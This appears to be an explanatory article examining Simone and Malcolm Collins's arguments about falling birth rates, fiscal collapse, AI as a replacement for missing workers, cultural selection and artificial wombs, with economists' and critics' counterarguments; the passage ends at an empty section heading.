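# Simone and Malcolm Collins on AI, falling birth rates and the future population

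## What do the Collinses say falling birth rates will do?

Simone and Malcolm Collins are American advocates of pronatalism, the view that societies should encourage or help people to have more children. They argue that birth rates in rich countries have fallen so far that pension systems, city budgets and eventually whole economies will fail within the lifetimes of people alive today. They call this demographic collapse. Artificial intelligence complicates the argument because machines might replace the missing workers, and the Collinses have discussed the two subjects together since at least 2022.

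The Collinses, who are married, run Pronatalist.org, a non-profit that campaigns on falling birth rates, and the Collins Institute, an education project. They host the podcast *Based Camp* and earn their living in private equity. They have published five books in a series called *The Pragmatist's Guide*, on life, relationships, sexuality, governance and crafting religion. Simone said on The Jim Rutt Show's *Malcolm and Simone Collins on Fertility Rates and Pronatalism* that Malcolm does most of the writing and she edits. Malcolm traces his interest in falling birth rates to South Korea, whose birth rate they mention in nearly everything they say on the subject.

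The usual measure of birth rates is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if current birth rates at each age held. In rich countries, a population holds steady without migration at a rate of about 2.1, which demographers call replacement level. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Births*, the US government's provisional count by Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, recorded 3,606,400 births in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, used the same data to calculate a US total fertility rate of 1.57, a record low.

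South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world, and has risen since. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives a final figure of 0.8 for 2025. The rate for the third quarter of 2026 was 0.9, and The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that births have risen for 27 months in a row.

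The Collinses think UN projections are too optimistic, and some economists agree. The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) concluded that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reported that they put the global replacement level nearer 2.20 births per woman, because more children die in poor countries, and that they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier than the UN does.

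### 100 Koreans and their great-grandchildren

In many interviews, the Collinses repeat a calculation from *Demographic Collapse* (2022), a post they wrote with a contributor called hath on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for people who use evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. The post forecast that South Korea would reach 0.7 children per woman within two years, which turned out to be close. At that rate, each generation is 0.35 times the size of the one before, since about half of any generation are women. So 100 Koreans would have 35 children, 12 grandchildren and about 4 great-grandchildren.

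| Children per woman | Children of 100 people | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the Collinses' figure) | 35 | 12 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 (South Korea, 2025) | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 (South Korea, third quarter of 2026) | 45 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 1.57 (United States, 2025) | 79 | 62 | 48 |

The Collinses caution that projecting any trend forever will make it look like a crisis. They write that they do it only to show what a steady fertility rate of 0.7 would mean, because people tend to picture population decline as a straight line when it compounds. The caveat matters because changes in the rate also compound. If the rate rose from 0.72 to 0.9 and stayed there for three generations, there would be nearly twice as many great-grandchildren. Those three generations would take about a hundred years, since the average Korean mother gives birth at 33.8.

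In interviews, the Collinses tend to leave out the caveat. Malcolm told RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that no economy can survive a 94% population collapse. He has usually treated the current rate as an optimistic assumption, because he expected it to keep falling. Even at 0.9 children per woman, great-grandchildren would number less than a tenth of their great-grandparents' generation.

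### Budgets, debt and Detroit

The Collinses treat an economy as the number of workers multiplied by what each one produces. For centuries both went up. They expect the number of workers to fall exponentially while output per worker rises linearly, so that the economy must eventually shrink, and the stock market with it. They think people will then stop investing in the future.

On Clearer Thinking's *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023), the host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that productivity growth of 1% a year is itself exponential. Malcolm granted this and fell back on the weaker claim that productivity grows slowly enough to look linear next to changes in population. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the country. At the American birth rate, and with no immigration, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the last, a decline of roughly 1% a year. Ordinary productivity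 growth could offset that. At South Korea's 2025 birth rate, the decline is nearer 3% a year, which ordinary productivity growth probably could not offset.

The number of retirees makes things harder than these totals suggest. In the forum post, hath gives China's dependency ratio (people too young or too old to work per person of working age) as 0.42, forecast to reach 0.60 by 2040.

The Collinses say debt turns a shrinking economy into a collapsing one. Suppose a city takes in $100 and owes $50 of it to pensioners, social programmes and lenders. If revenue grows by half, those commitments shrink to a third of the budget. If revenue falls by 30%, the city still owes $50 and has $20 left for everything else, 60% less than before. If revenue falls by 40%, it has $10 left.

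The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how much of the budget is fixed. New York spends 7.2% of its budget on debt, by the Collinses' figures. If that were its only fixed cost, the same 30% fall in revenue would cut its usable money by 32%. They reply that the debt figure excludes pensions. On The Jim Rutt Show, Malcolm put New York's real commitments, including unpaid pension contributions, at close to 45% of the budget, which would make the loss about 55%.

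The Collinses say less about how quickly revenue would fall. If it simply followed population, a 30% fall would take more than 35 years at the American rate and about 12 at the Korean one, counting from when the smaller generations had replaced the larger ones. A city can pay off a lot of bonds in 35 years. The Collinses expect revenue to fall faster than population because people move. As services get worse, the rich leave, which reduces revenue again and makes services even worse. They point out that 38,700 New Yorkers, half a percent of the city, pay 42.5% of its taxes.

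Their worked example is Detroit. It lost around 600,000 residents between 1950 and 1980, and when it went bankrupt, half of its $18 billion debt consisted of obligations to workers, including pensions and healthcare for people who had already retired. The city went on maintaining streets, sewers and power lines for empty buildings that brought in no tax. It had the highest property taxes in the country by 2014, and it made plans to bulldoze about a fifth of its area. (The Collinses also give a 60% population decline, which does not fit the same dates. Detroit had about 1.85 million people in 1950, so 600,000 is roughly a third, and the loss reached 60% only around 2010.)

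The Collinses admit in the post that Detroit declined because industry collapsed and people left, not because of low birth rates. They use it as a case study of what falling population and revenue do to a city in a rich country, which seems fair. It is much weaker as a forecast. People can leave a city far faster than low fertility can empty it. But Detroit was also part of a growing country that could absorb its residents and help with its debts, and a country whose cities were all shrinking at once would have no such help.

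Malcolm made a similar point when Greenberg brought up Japan, where the population has shrunk and the stock market stagnated for years without anything like a dark age. Malcolm answered that Japan can carry its debt only because the rest of the world still works. He expects collapse to look more like Roman Gaul than an action film, with some goods no longer arriving, social programmes fading and nobody repairing the aqueduct. He is frightened because this time the governments in trouble would have nuclear weapons. This is the most speculative part of the case, and he offered no model that leads from Korean birth rates to that outcome.

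Neither of them wants endless population growth, or even a constant population. Simone told Greenberg that they want a "soft landing", with governments and cultures preparing for the decline, and that a smaller world worries her less than the disappearance of cultures that have few children. The fiscal argument has stayed much the same. In May 2026 both Collinses joined a round table on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, where the discussion again included the claims that government is a Ponzi scheme and that pensions are crowding out police and fire services. StationLM's *Birth Rate Debate* (2026) transcribes the discussion without speaker labels.

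### Why they do not expect governments to fix it

The Collinses set up Pronatalist.org partly to reach policymakers, but then concluded that there were probably no feasible policy answers and moved their effort elsewhere. In the forum post, they give government policy a low chance of success. They say a policy would have to raise fertility by at least 25% over the long term to stave off collapse, and that Poland's programme raised births by at most 6%. They accept that cheap childcare raises birth rates, but say the effect is far too small. They also doubt that lack of money is the cause of falling birth rates, since poorer countries and poorer families tend to have more children.

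Malcolm has continued to argue that spending money does little to raise birth rates. He told Clearer Thinking that Hungary spent 5% of its GDP in a year and raised its birth rate by about 1.6%. He also described a review of research on cash payments in which the least precise studies found the biggest effects, a pattern that usually means the real effect is small. MercatorNet's *The pro-family power couple and their out-of-the-box approach to population decline* discusses an essay of his with a subheading that begins "You can't buy fertility".

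The Collinses place their hopes in culture. If a third of a group have no children and a third have two, the remaining third need more than four each for the group to hold its size. The Collinses argue that few people will have more than two children for convenience or happiness, so large families need some other reason. Religion used to provide one, but what they call the urban monoculture, a shared secular culture of big cities, does not. They want families to build new traditions that will last for generations. They think governments could help mainly by removing obstacles to having large families. Simone's example is car-seat rules, which make a third child awkward to transport.

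The Collinses rate the cultural route's chance of success as high, with some risk of bad outcomes. That rating seems hard to justify. Some religious groups still have large families, but their traditions are old and inherited, and nobody has yet shown that a newly designed tradition can have the same effect.

When Greenberg asked what would prove them wrong, Malcolm said a country that significantly turned its birth rate around, and he named Korea. If South Korea's rate for all of 2026 is 0.9, as The Korea Times expects on current trends, it will have risen 25% in three years, the size of increase the Collinses asked for. The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026) attributes the rise partly to government policies, along with a post-pandemic boost. South Korea's statistics ministry cites more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and warmer attitudes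 to having children. A larger group of thirty-somethings produces more births without necessarily raising the number per woman, so it explains the birth count better than the rate. Warmer attitudes are arguably a cultural change, which would fit the Collinses' theory.

Three years is too short to count as the long term, and a fertility rate of 0.9 is less than half of replacement. Marriages also fell 11.7% in September, though the ministry thinks couples were waiting for a holiday to pass and for payments to newlyweds to start next year. So the test has not yet been met. But Malcolm said in 2023 that the Korean decline did not appear to have a floor, and for now that looks wrong.

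### Economists and critics who see it differently

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, who wrote *After the Spike*, a book about global depopulation, share the Collinses' worry but reject most of their programme. They told Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, that they want more people mainly because people make discoveries. A child who swallows an antibiotic uses up the pill, but anyone can use the formula again, and a larger population comes up with more formulas. They would like the world to be moving towards a stable population in the 22nd century. Geruso says of the present that "this is not a crisis", because the world's population will keep growing for decades.

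They largely agree with the Collinses about money. Geruso says that baby bonuses and tax credits do very little, and that organised childcare does the most but still not much. Coercion doesn't work any better. Romania's ban on abortion in the 1960s roughly doubled births for a year or two, but about a decade later the rate was close to where it had started. The two sides disagree more about urgency, though they are partly talking about different things, since growth in the world's population doesn't help a Korean city pay its pensions.

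Spears also doubts that culture will protect a group from falling birth rates. In the middle of the twentieth century, Quebec's Catholics had some of the largest families anywhere, for cultural reasons, but their birth rates have since fallen to about the same level as their neighbours'. He thinks people forget Quebec when they think of the Amish. This is a problem for the Collinses, because their plan depends on children keeping to the family's ways.

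The law professor Michelle Oberman predicts that American pronatalist policy will fail, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem* (2026). She mainly criticises restrictions on contraception, which the Collinses also oppose; Simone says they want to defend reproductive rights. Unlike the Collinses, Oberman holds that Scandinavian and other European countries have found policies that stabilise fertility. Recent figures cast doubt on this. Spears says Sweden's fertility rate fell from about 1.7 in 2018 to about 1.4, and Geruso notes that Sweden, Denmark and Finland all have lower rates than the United States.

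Others doubt that governments should try to raise birth rates at all. The economist Catherine Pakaluk, who has studied women with large families, told Brown (2025), in *Make America Fertile Again*, that decades of experience show states cannot raise births, and that fertility should never be a government target. Hannah Cox, who runs the media platform BASEDPolitics, said in the same article that a falling birth rate is fine in a free-market economy, especially one open to immigrants, and that politicians would simply have to reform Social Security.

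The Collinses respond that the supply of immigrants is running out, since Latin America as a whole fell below replacement fertility in about 2019. This is a reasonable objection to immigration as a permanent solution for every country at once, but a weaker one for a single rich country that can still attract people, which is the case Cox had in mind.

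## Can automation make up for a shrinking workforce?

If the supply of immigrants runs out, machines might do the missing work. The Collinses raised this possibility in *Demographic Collapse*, in a short passage on how the disaster they forecast might not happen. They wrote that throughout history technology could raise only output per worker, which is one half of their formula for the economy, but that AI can also add to the number of workers because it has to reproduce only the part of a person that contributes economically. They asked how many artists DALL-E 2, an early image generator, could replace, and how many other jobs might go to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released.

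The distinction is partly a matter of how statisticians count output. A power loom also did the work of several weavers, and they would count that as higher output per weaver. AI that lets an accountant take on twice as many clients is counted the same way. The difference becomes real when a machine does the whole job without human help. Output then no longer depends on the size of a country's population, and a firm can add workers by buying computers.

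Partial automation falls well short of that. If machines take over half of everyone's tasks and the other half take as long as before, each person can do at most twice as much. At 0.7 children per woman, each generation is about a third the size of the last, so machines would have to do two thirds of the work for the children to match their parents' output, and eight ninths for the grandchildren to do so. A smaller population also consumes less, so output doesn't have to match exactly, but the share of work machines must do keeps rising as long as the birth rate stays low.

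One reader of the post objected that progress in AI would probably make demographic collapse irrelevant. Simone Collins answered that "AI can fix it" is not a good enough response, because people could say it about almost any problem, from climate change to the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Another commenter replied that AI was more likely to reduce the burden of labour than to solve either of those problems. This commenter's argument seems stronger, because developers build AI to do work, and a shortage of workers is closer to that purpose than a warming climate is. Simone's reply is still a fair warning against planning on a technology before it exists, and the post itself calls AGI a wild card.

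### Compounding on both sides

Malcolm conceded to Greenberg that productivity growth compounds too, so the claim that the economy must eventually shrink depends on whether the workforce shrinks faster than productivity grows.

A worked example, not the Collinses' own, shows this. Its assumptions are 30 years between generations, no migration, a replacement level of 2.1 births per woman, and a workforce that shrinks in step with births. Output per worker grows by 2.1% a year, the latest US growth rate for output per hour, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026.

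| Children per woman | Workforce, change per year | Total output, change per year | Productivity growth needed to keep total output level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the post's figure for the EU) | −1.1% | +1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 (South Korea, third quarter of 2026) | −2.8% | −0.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 (South Korea, 2025) | −3.2% | −1.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.7 (the Collinses' figure for South Korea) | −3.6% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

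If productivity rose by a fixed 2.1% of today's level each year, the European economy would peak after about 40 years and then shrink for good. If the growth compounds, the economy keeps growing. So the Collinses are wrong that a fertility rate of 1.5 must shrink an economy, though with productivity growth of only 1% a year, total output would stay roughly flat. At Korean birth rates, they are right unless productivity growth speeds up a lot. At a fertility rate of 0.7, AI would have to raise annual productivity growth by about 1.6 percentage points, indefinitely, just to keep the economy the same size.

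A better argument for their pessimism about productivity is that a smaller population comes up with fewer ideas. Spears and Geruso give this as a reason for wanting more people, and a participant in the *Modern Wisdom* discussion that StationLM transcribed made the same argument. Another participant pointed out that if women have one child each, every generation is half the size of the last, and all future births together equal only one present generation. The number of future inventors would then be finite.

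The economist Charles Jones modelled this formally in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, people produce ideas and ideas raise living standards. If the population shrinks permanently, new ideas eventually stop coming and living standards level off. Productivity growth of 2.1% a year would then not last, and the table above would be too optimistic. The argument assumes that only people do research, and the participant who made it on *Modern Wisdom* allowed that AI might change that. Finding new ideas is probably the most valuable thing AI could do here, because it would raise output everywhere and not only in the jobs AI took over.

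### A smaller economy can have richer people

Total output can shrink while most people get richer. In the 0.7 case, after two generations, there would be one ninth as many workers, each producing about three and a half times as much, so the economy would be about 39% of its former size. Output per person would still have grown, though by less than output per worker if a larger share of people had retired.

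Debt is one reason total income matters. As in the Collinses' city example, the sum owed stays the same when taxpayers disappear, so a higher average income helps only if it rises enough to make up for the lost taxpayers. Most rich countries owe more than a year's output. In *What AI windfall?*, Bahceli (2026) reported for Reuters that economists expect an AI productivity boom, if one comes, to slow the growth of these debts and give governments more time. They do not expect it to be the main solution, and they still regard demographics as the biggest challenge.

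In pension systems where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, the share of their wages that workers must pay equals the pension as a fraction of the average wage, multiplied by the number of pensioners per worker. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects 52 people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age by 2060, almost three times the 1980 ratio, and more than 70 in some countries. If everyone of working age had a job and pensions were worth half the average wage, workers in 2060 would have to pay 26% of their wages. On the same assumptions, they would have paid about 9% in 1980.

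Productivity growth lowers that 26% only if pensions rise more slowly than wages. If a country ties pensions to wages, productivity growth raises both, and pensions still take the same share of wages. If it ties them to prices, 30 years of productivity growth at 2.1% would cut the cost of today's pension from 26% of wages to about 14%, but pensioners would fall steadily behind everyone else.

A machine that replaces a worker counts as a worker in the Collinses' formula because it keeps up output, but it earns no wage and pays no pension contributions. A country could therefore have plenty of output and still have an insolvent pension system. Fixing that would take a political decision to tax profits or machines.

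### What economists expect AI to do in Korea

A note in the Collinses' post suggested counting how many people do each job and working out which jobs machines could take over. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of Korea have since done something similar for South Korea. In *Transforming the Future*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks and measured how far the skills it needs overlap with what AI can do. They found a high overlap for about half of Korean workers. About 24% of all workers were in jobs where AI would probably help them, such as many professional jobs, and 27% were in jobs where it was more likely to replace them, such as clerical work.

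The economists finished the paper in January 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so their estimate is probably too low. The paper is still useful for seeing which kinds of work AI affects. The Collinses' hardest question in 2022 was how a city like Seoul could keep its electricity and infrastructure working with so few young people. Much of this upkeep is physical work on pipes, cables and roads, which presumably falls in the half of employment that AI affected least, so software alone would not be enough.

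Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reports the same project's simulation of the effect on the whole economy. If only the number of workers changed, Korean output would fall by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. AI would add between 4.2% and 12.6% to output, depending on the scenario. Output would still fall by 5.9% in the best scenario, where AI complements workers and raises productivity across the economy, and by about 13% in the worst. AI would have to add about 20% to cancel the fall completely.

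The baseline in that simulation leaves out ordinary productivity growth, so it doesn't forecast that Korea's economy will be smaller in 2050. A fall of 16.5% over 27 years is just under 0.7% a year. IMF staff writing for Inter Press Service in 2025 put the drag on growth at 0.67 percentage points a year, with the labour force shrinking by more than a quarter by 2050. Both rates are much lower than the 3% or so in the worked example, because almost everyone who will be working in 2050 has already been born. The steeper decline would come later, if birth rates stayed this low.

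The Bank of Korea estimates that the country's economy can grow by about 2% a year at present, down from about 5% in the early 2000s, and that this rate may fall below 1% in the 2040s, according to Asia Business Daily's *Potential Growth Rate Expected to Plunge to Low to Mid 1% Range*. An earlier study by one of the bank's economists, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea's Warning*, found that output would start to shrink in the 2040s if productivity failed to improve. The Collinses' prediction of a shrinking Korean economy is therefore close to what the central bank thinks could happen without better productivity, although the slow decline the bank describes does not resemble Roman Gaul's.

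Korea's public finances look worse than its growth figures. Anand and Selim (2026) note in *As Korea Ages, Fiscal Reforms Can Help Safeguard Government Finances* that about a fifth of Koreans are already 65 or older, more than triple the share in the 1990s. Pensions and medical care could cost 20% of GDP by 2050, according to Bank of Korea research in Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032*. An AI boom worth 12.6% of GDP would help pay for this, but the government would collect only part of that gain in tax.

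Other remedies would also have modest effects. IMF staff modelled a reform that would raise the share of older Koreans in the labour force by 3 percentage points and halve the gap between men and women. It would offset about a fifth of the effect of ageing by 2050. *Enhancing productivity and growth in an ageing society*, an OECD paper, similarly concludes that longer working lives in rich countries generally make up for only part of the loss of workers.

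There is some evidence that worker shortages lead to automation. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopted more industrial robots. In earlier work they found no sign that GDP per person had grown more slowly in faster-ageing countries since 1990, which counts against any simple link from ageing to poverty. But most of those countries' populations were ageing but had not yet shrunk much, and none had had a birth rate as low as South Korea's for long.

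Ageing may also make new technology harder to use. In *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, André and Schief (2026) used an OECD survey of adult skills and found that workers' exposure to automation fell quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI. This could help a country short of young workers, but only if people retrain, change jobs and start new firms, which they may do less in an older society.

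Researchers at SEACEN, a research and training centre for Asian central banks, are more optimistic. They concluded in 2026 that demographic shifts are "not inherently deflationary or restrictive to growth", although technology affects some sectors more than others. Speakers at a symposium held by the Bank of Korea and Yonsei University agreed that AI was essential both for elderly care and for filling jobs, according to Financial News' *An Aging Korean Society* (2026).

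### Ruined cities and empty ones

The Collinses described what automation's success or failure might look like in a 2025 episode of *Based Camp*, *What Does A Birth Rate Collapse Future Look Like?* In Malcolm's original picture of the future, AI arrives too late to fix everything. People living 150 years from now explore decayed buildings accompanied by a drone, and avoid the cities because the buildings might fall on them. In the other version, AI maintains every road and building, whether or not anyone uses them. Cities are eerily empty apart from a large, lively Orthodox Jewish quarter, and drones police the rest.

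Malcolm himself gave a good reason to doubt the second picture. He explained that owners repair houses because they expect them to hold their value, and stop when prices look certain to fall. The same reasoning applies to whoever owns the machines. Unless repairs became almost free, or someone ordered the machines to keep making them anyway, a shrinking city would do better to demolish empty districts, as Detroit planned to.

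In the first scenario, automation has little time to make up for the missing workers. The Collinses showed photographs of three ordinary Detroit houses that stood abandoned in 2011. One had collapsed by 2013, and almost nothing remained by 2015. They estimate that an unused building usually turns to rubble in about 15 years. If the machines arrived 20 years late, there would be little left to maintain, and they would have to rebuild from scratch.

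Malcolm and Simone emphasise different points about timing. In a later episode, *Does AI Make Communism Feasible?*, Malcolm said that automation, even of physical labour, is coming faster than people realise and will probably change what an economy means within their lifetimes. Simone said that AI would not be ready in time to rescue the systems that demographic collapse is going to break, and that she expects them to crumble completely. Both could be right if those systems broke down before automation changed the economy.

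Simone says that in 2033 or 2034, Social Security, the US public pension scheme, will be able to pay only 75% to 80% of what it owes. She expects the government to print money to cover the rest, because older voters will not accept less. Malcolm thought it might raise the retirement age. Either would hurt, but a shortfall of 20% to 25% is far from a collapse of the system. A 25% to 33% rise in payroll tax revenue would close the gap if benefits stayed the same. AI could produce some of that rise by increasing wages, but it could also widen the gap by replacing the people who pay the tax.

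### Power, water and prices

Simone also argued in the 2025 episode that AI will make things worse, and sooner, and Malcolm agreed. She said the data centres that run AI draw heavily on local electricity grids, which can cause blackouts and raise bills, and use drinkable water for cooling. She listed northern Virginia, eastern Oregon, central Washington, Phoenix, Texas and California as places already affected, and said Pennsylvania, where the Collinses live, would be next. She expected AI companies to have the money and lobbyists to get the power and water they want.

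She sees this as another expense for households already paying more for food and medicine. A retiree whose pension buys less every year would also pay more to run the air conditioning. Simone recommended backup generators, while Malcolm first said people didn't need to prepare because prices would fluctuate so much, then partly changed his mind.

The strain on power grids is real. She cited warnings from the US Department of Energy and independent grid monitors that the system could not handle the boom without rapid upgrades. But she gave no figures for how much bills had risen or how much of the rise came from AI, and the link to birth rates is weak. A country with a growing population would have the same trouble powering its data centres, and probably more, because its households would also want more electricity. A country can also build power stations in a few years, far faster than it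 can raise a generation of workers. The Collinses seem to accept this. In their notes to *OpenAI Releases a "Plan" for Humans Once We Are No Longer Needed*, a 2026 episode, they call OpenAI's proposal for public and private money to expand energy supply a "no brainer".

### Which countries could tax the machines?

According to those notes, AI agents could also replace entire workforces, and OpenAI's proposals amount to an admission that paid jobs are going to disappear. OpenAI suggested shifting taxes from wages towards capital gains, company profits and possibly automated labour, and creating a public fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. This is roughly what a pension system would need if machines did the work. The Collinses were suspicious of the fund, because a company becomes very hard to oppose once every citizen's finances depend on it. They also doubted that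 existing safety nets would work at the scale required.

Malcolm expects AI profits to stay in the countries that have AI companies. In the 2025 episode, he guessed that the United States and China might pay a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, and that no other country would, because no other country has such profits to tax. Simone doubted that governments would deliver a UBI at all, and pointed to South Africa, which promised people housing that it could not provide.

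If Malcolm is right, automation would least help many of the countries the Collinses worry about most, since Italy and Japan would have to buy their artificial workers from abroad. But his guess is too narrow, because a country that imports AI still gets the extra output, and it can tax the local firms that profit from it and the people who buy what they sell. Companies that train AI models don't get all the profits either. South Korea, whose low birth rate is the most famous in the Collinses' argument, accounted for about 23% of the world's chip exports in the first half of 2024, according to Chang and colleagues. Demand from AI helped drive those exports, and South Korea is one of the countries best placed to tax the boom.

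## Does AI make having children more or less urgent?

Simone and Malcolm Collins would still urge people to have children even if machines did all the work, because they also care about which cultures survive. A machine can do a Korean engineer's job without adding anyone to the next generation of Koreans. In the 2022 forum post, they proposed an "endangered list" of cultures with very low birth rates. Their candidates included Koreans, Italians, Jains and Parsis. They put the birth rate of the Parsis, a religious community of about 50,000 people, at 0.89 children per woman.

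AI could therefore make children less necessary to the economy but no less necessary to a culture. In the 2025 episode on life after a birth rate collapse, the Collinses called the present a choke point in human history. Malcolm said that families who combine high fertility with advanced technology could "win the entire civilizational game", and that people without children would have no place in the future.

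The 2022 post includes a calculation to show how much a few families could matter. If one family had eight children in each generation for eleven generations, its descendants would outnumber everyone alive today. Eight to the eleventh power is about 8.6 billion, but the calculation assumes that nobody leaves and that the descendants never marry each other. If half of each generation gave up the family's ways, about 4 million people in the eleventh would still follow them. If 80% did, fewer than 200 would.

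### The selection argument

Cultures can grow by persuading outsiders or by raising children. According to the post, secular cultures persuade many outsiders and raise few children. Based on people they knew, the Collinses guessed that effective altruists, the forum's readers, had about 0.7 children per woman. A culture like that needs a steady supply of recruits from families that have more children.

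People differ in how readily they join, and the Collinses think the difference is partly genetic. They cite twin research that puts the genetic share of political affiliation at about 40%, and a study that puts it at 30% to 50% for behaviour that benefits others. Since recruits have few children, the traits that made them easy to recruit become rarer in each generation. A growing share of the people who remain come from groups that resist outside ideas, and the Collinses expect these groups to be more religious and more alike. Eventually the population grows again from these groups. The Collinses compare this to pesticide in groundwater, which kills most plants and leaves the resistant ones to spread.

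Their main example is Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose families often have ten or more children. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that 80% of those children leave, and concluded that the movement was no threat to secular society. The Collinses replied that those who leave take with them the dispositions that made them leave, so each generation that stays will be less likely to leave. On Alexander's figures, the movement would hardly grow, because 20% of ten children is two per couple. The Collinses' argument depends on the share who leave falling, but they gave no figures showing that it has.

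Through Pronatalist.org, the Collinses paid Mohammed Ali Alvi, a researcher at the Mayo Clinic, to look for traits that go with large families in survey data from Clearer Thinking. They had expected to find only religious extremism. They say the results were worse, and that America is heading for an "ISIS-ocracy". They had not formally published the analysis because they lacked the money. A survey of who has children today also cannot separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

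A paper that the couple cited in the comments is better evidence. In *Differential Fertility Makes Society More Conservative on Family Values* (2020), Vogl and Freese estimated how much conservatives' larger families had changed American opinion between 2004 and 2018. They found that 54.8 million adults opposed same-sex marriage, compared with an estimated 46.9 million if family size had made no difference. So the effect the Collinses describe is real, but it only slowed the change in opinion. Support for same-sex marriage still rose from 42% to 67% in Gallup's polls over the same years.

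### From individual heritability to whole cultures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population living in particular conditions, that goes with genetic differences. Breeders use it to predict the effect of selection:

change in the average per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average person and the average parent, counting each parent once for every child.

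The Collinses do not make this calculation, but their 40% figure is enough for a rough version. The table assumes that openness to secular culture follows a bell curve and that the more open half of each generation has fewer children than the other half. It shows how many people would be as open as today's more open half.

| Children per woman (less open half / more open half) | Now | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
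|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 / 1.2 | 50% | 48% | 45% | 32% |
| 4 / 0.7 | 50% | 41% | 25% | 1% |

With a modest gap in family size, selection shifts the population by two percentage points in about 30 years, while American opinion on same-sex marriage shifted by 25 points in 14 years. If half a country had four children each and the other half had 0.7, the Collinses' forecast would come true within about a century. Some small religious groups do have families that large, but such a gap across a whole country would be extraordinary. Children also learn from their parents, which would speed up the change, while people who leave religious families and become secular would slow it down.

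When commenters questioned the move from individuals to populations, the couple replied, among other things, that genes predict groups better than individuals. If each of 100,000 cards has a 60% chance of carrying a blue dot, nobody can be sure about any one card, but the total will be very close to 60,000. That is right as long as the 60% stays the same. Averaging cancels out luck, but not a change in schooling, religion or what the political parties stand for, because such a change affects the whole group at once. For example, the birth rate among Quebec's Catholics fell far too quickly for genes to explain.

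### What the critics objected to

One commenter accused the post of genetic determinism, homophobia and ethnonationalism. This commenter accepted that genes influence personality but doubted that they determine how societies turn out, and thought that concern about the "right people" having children clashed with effective altruism's commitment to weighing everyone's interests equally. Another commenter doubted that hostility to gay people gives a culture any real advantage, and suggested that tolerance and small families both result from technological and cultural progress.

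Simone replied that they were only pointing out that traits are heritable, not trying to get the "right" people to have children. She said they wanted a wide range of cultures and ethnicities to survive. They also feared that a hard landing would produce a society that did not support gay rights.

The charge of determinism seems too strong, since most of the variation in a trait that is 40% heritable has other causes, and the Collinses' main remedy is cultural. The charge of elitism is harder to dismiss. In their post, the Collinses describe being susceptible to low-fertility ideas as "essentially a terminal genetic condition", and they hope for more children from groups whose values they share, such as equal treatment of women. That is a preference about who has children, though it covers several groups and excludes force. The Collinses also wrote that a future populated mainly by their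 own descendants would be bad, and that they published the post partly to find other families.

### Artificial wombs and state-made citizens

Artificial wombs would let a small number of committed families, or a government, produce many more children. In a 2022 post, the Collinses gave the idea a "High" chance of success, with some risk of bad outcomes. They argued that it would make pregnancy equal for men and women, and that parents who already have five children can raise another fairly cheaply. The rating seems to assume that somebody builds the device. They wrote in the same post that nobody had a working artificial placenta, and that the field sometimes went almost a decade without progress because it was so poorly funded.

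In 2025, Simone and Malcolm Collins discussed news reports of a Chinese "pregnancy robot", which both dismissed as fake. Malcolm said the real technology was at least "maybe six years" from use in humans, and that he knew the state of the field because he and Simone were interested in investing in it.

Six years looks optimistic. In 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, but the lambs had already spent most of the pregnancy inside their mothers. In 2021, a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew mouse embryos outside the womb for about six days, roughly from day 5 to day 11 of a 20-day pregnancy. Neither experiment took an animal from embryo to birth, which is what the Collinses have in mind. A device for very premature babies could arrive much sooner, but it would do little for the birth rate because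 it would only save babies whose mothers were already pregnant.

The Collinses have also become more worried about who would use the technology. The 2022 post suggested that South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates might pay to develop it, and that China might start producing state-sponsored children without waiting for it. In 2025, they predicted that China would be the first country to "print" its own citizens. Malcolm cited the forced abortions of the one-child era as proof that the government would go that far, and said officials there now struggle to win promotion with fewer than three children. Simone added that a state could engineer people to depend on a chemical only it could make, so they could never emigrate. She saw this as a reason to build successful societies that protect reproductive choice, including the choice to have no children.

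China's record makes coercion plausible. But an artificial womb replaces only pregnancy, and a state that used the technology to produce a million babies would still need people to raise them. AI also weakens the motive. If machines can do the work, a government short of workers can buy machines, which need no schooling or pensions. It would want children born this way mainly for national survival, or to have soldiers and loyal subjects.

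### AI-run communities for the people left behind

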